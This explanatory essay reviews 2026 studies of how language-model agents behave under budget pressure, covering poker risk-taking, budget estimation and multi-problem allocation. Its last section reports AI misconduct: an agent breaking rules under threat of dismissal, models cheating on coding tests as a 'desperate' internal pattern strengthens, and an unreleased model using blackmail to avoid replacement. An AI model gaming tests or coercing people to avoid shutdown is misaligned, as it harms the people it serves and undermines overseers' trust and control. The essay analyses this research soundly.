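*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a poker experiment in which newer models became more cautious when they had fewer chips. The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Each table had six players, who started with 1,000 chips each. The researchers then cut one player's stack to 500 or 100 chips and left the others unchanged. They ran each condition ten times, with 100 hands per run.

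Rong and colleagues measured how often each model chose to enter a hand and how often it raised before the first shared cards appeared. With 1,000 chips, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models entered between 18% and 23%. With fewer chips, most models entered fewer hands, and MiMo's participation fell the most. With only 100 chips, GPT-5.4 still entered many hands but raised less often. Gemini hardly changed. The researchers conclude that there was no uniform "last stand".

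This is good evidence that a low balance does not by itself make these models reckless, but weaker evidence about what they would do if gambling could save them. In the coin game, a player with $1 can win $10 but lose only $1. In poker, a player with 100 chips can lose at most 100 in a hand but can also win at most 100 from each opponent, so having few chips does not create the same incentive to gamble.

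The models also had no target to reach. Rong and colleagues described only the current hand to them and did not ask them to survive, so the models had no reason to plan for running out of chips. Forced bets took an average of 2.5 chips a hand from each player. If the stack carried over between hands, a player who started with 100 chips and always folded would be broke after about 40 hands, and taking more risk might have been the only way to last all 100.

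Entering fewer hands is also not quite the same as avoiding variance, because a strong hand makes money on average and a risk-neutral player would play it.

The same difficulty affects *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation in which agents spend energy to work and earn it back from jobs. When the researchers cut the number of jobs per round from 12 to 6, the larger models stayed active for fewer rounds, but three small ones stayed active throughout. Two agents took on more hard jobs than before and did them more successfully. Hard jobs may be riskier, but these agents were earning about 1.3 units of energy for each unit they spent, so they may have chosen hard jobs for the higher reward.

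### Estimating and dividing a budget

Most work on language models and budgets concerns a different skill, estimating how much of the budget a task will use. An agent that misjudges this may persist too long or stop too soon even if it has no preference about risk.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B on four kinds of task: a box-pushing puzzle, web research, software repair and running a warehouse. Each model first did the task with no budget limit. The researchers then replayed the record up to each step and asked the same model how much more it would need, or whether it could no longer succeed within the budget.

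On all four tasks, all five models were more likely to underestimate than overestimate how much more budget they would need. On attempts that went on to fail, they predicted success more than 70% of the time even after using 60% of the budget. Models that were good at a task were not much better at predicting how much budget it would take.

These models expected to succeed even as they kept spending tokens on hopeless tasks. Their behaviour can look like that of a bank gambling for resurrection, but the bank's owners may know that they will probably fail. An agent that doesn't recognise its shortfall has no reason to gamble because of it. If leftover tokens are worth nothing to the agent, even a tiny chance of success justifies continuing.

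Stopping early is no better as a sign of caution, because it involves no choice between a steady option and a variable one. Lin and colleagues found that ending an attempt once the model called it impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed attempts but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. That trade is useful to whoever pays for the tokens.

Agents can also stop early because they don't know how much of their budget is left. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, let Gemini 2.5 Pro make up to 100 searches and 100 page visits for each hard research question. It used about 14 searches and one visit, and got 12.6% of the questions right. With a running count of what remained, it got 14.6% right. When the limit was ten of each, the count raised its accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%. The researchers also gave the model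 advice on how to use its tools at different budget levels, so any change in its behaviour as the budget fell may just have come from following that advice.

Sometimes a designer builds the change in behaviour into the software around the model. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, have a model score several lines of reasoning, then choose which to continue with a probability proportional to

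V^(1/r)

where V is the score and r is the fraction of the budget left. Suppose two lines score 0.8 and 0.4. With the full budget, the program picks the better one 67% of the time. With a quarter left, it picks it 94% of the time. The agent becomes more single-minded as its budget shrinks, but the formula does this, and the score measures progress rather than variance.

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test of budgeting. It gave models six problems at once with one shared budget, set at either 20% or 80% of what each model would normally use. In the half of the experiment where models could use tools, they could also see how many actions they had left. The six main models included some of the newest in any of these experiments, such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, which came out between April and June 2026, though stronger models have come out since.

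The researchers compared each model's score with the score from the best division of the same budget, which they worked out from the model's results on each problem alone. The best division scored higher in 71 of 72 comparisons. Some of that gap was unavoidable, because the researchers chose the division after seeing which problems the model could solve.

The failures look more like poor planning than risk-seeking. Under the tighter budget with tools, most of the models lost points mainly because they used up the budget on other problems. GPT-5.5 and Tencent's Hy-3 could see how many actions they had left but, by the researchers' criteria, never substantially changed their plans in response to what they had learned. The other four models did so in 38% to 63% of attempts.

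When the models had no tools, the first problem took 21% to 53% of their output under the tighter budget, whereas an equal split would have given it 17%. The problems were in random order, so the models seem to have used a large share of their output on whichever came first. Each correct answer earned one point regardless of how many others the model got right, so there was no target score that would reward a gamble.

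### Threats, shortcuts and rule-breaking

Some of the most alarming reports about models under pressure concern what they are willing to do rather than how much variance they accept. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) presents 1,000 test cases in which a model faces a threat to its survival. In the case study that led to these test cases, researchers told an agent that it would be dismissed if its company kept losing money. The agent worked properly under normal conditions but broke rules under the threat.

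A threat can also make a model hesitate. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), researchers told agents in a simulated world to fetch treasure from beyond a poisonous area. Some turned aside or moved back and forth at its edge instead of crossing. The researchers call this a survival instinct. It is caution in the everyday sense, but it does not show that the agents dislike variance, because an agent that values its survival also expects a worse average result from crossing.

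The AI developer Anthropic has looked for a mechanism that might connect pressure with rule-breaking. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions. They derived a pattern for each emotion by recording the model's internal activity as it processed that emotion's stories and subtracting the average across all emotions. The pattern for "desperate" makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely in the model's output. The researchers stress that such patterns do not mean the model feels anything.

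Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, includes one example of a shrinking budget. Deep into a coding session, the "desperate" pattern became active when the model noticed how many tokens it had used. This single example does not show the model taking a shortcut.

The evidence on shortcuts comes from programming tasks that the model could not complete without cheating. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger with each failed attempt and peaked as the model considered cheating on the tests. Artificially strengthening this pattern made the model cheat more often, and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it cheat less.

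They ran a similar test with an early, unreleased version of the model. It played an email assistant that learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Across a set of such scenarios, this version used blackmail 22% of the time. Strengthening "desperate" raised the rate and strengthening "calm" lowered it. Anthropic reports that the released model rarely behaves this way.

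These experiments are good evidence that the "desperate" pattern can cause rule-breaking. To connect the pattern with budgets, we would also need to know that running low on tokens regularly activates it strongly enough to affect behavior. The pattern became active when the model read another character's desperate emails, so it may have appeared in the coding session partly because of what the text was about.

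Even if low budgets lead to cheating, the cheating isn't necessarily risk-seeking. Suppose an honest program passes its tests 30% of the time and a cheating one always passes. If the model cares only about passing, cheating has a higher average payoff and lower variance, so even a risk-averse model would choose it. Cheating is a gamble only if the model might be caught and penalized. An experimenter would therefore have to vary the chance of being caught to measure the model's attitude to risk. To learn whether the model respects the rules, the experimenter should test it when that chance is zero.
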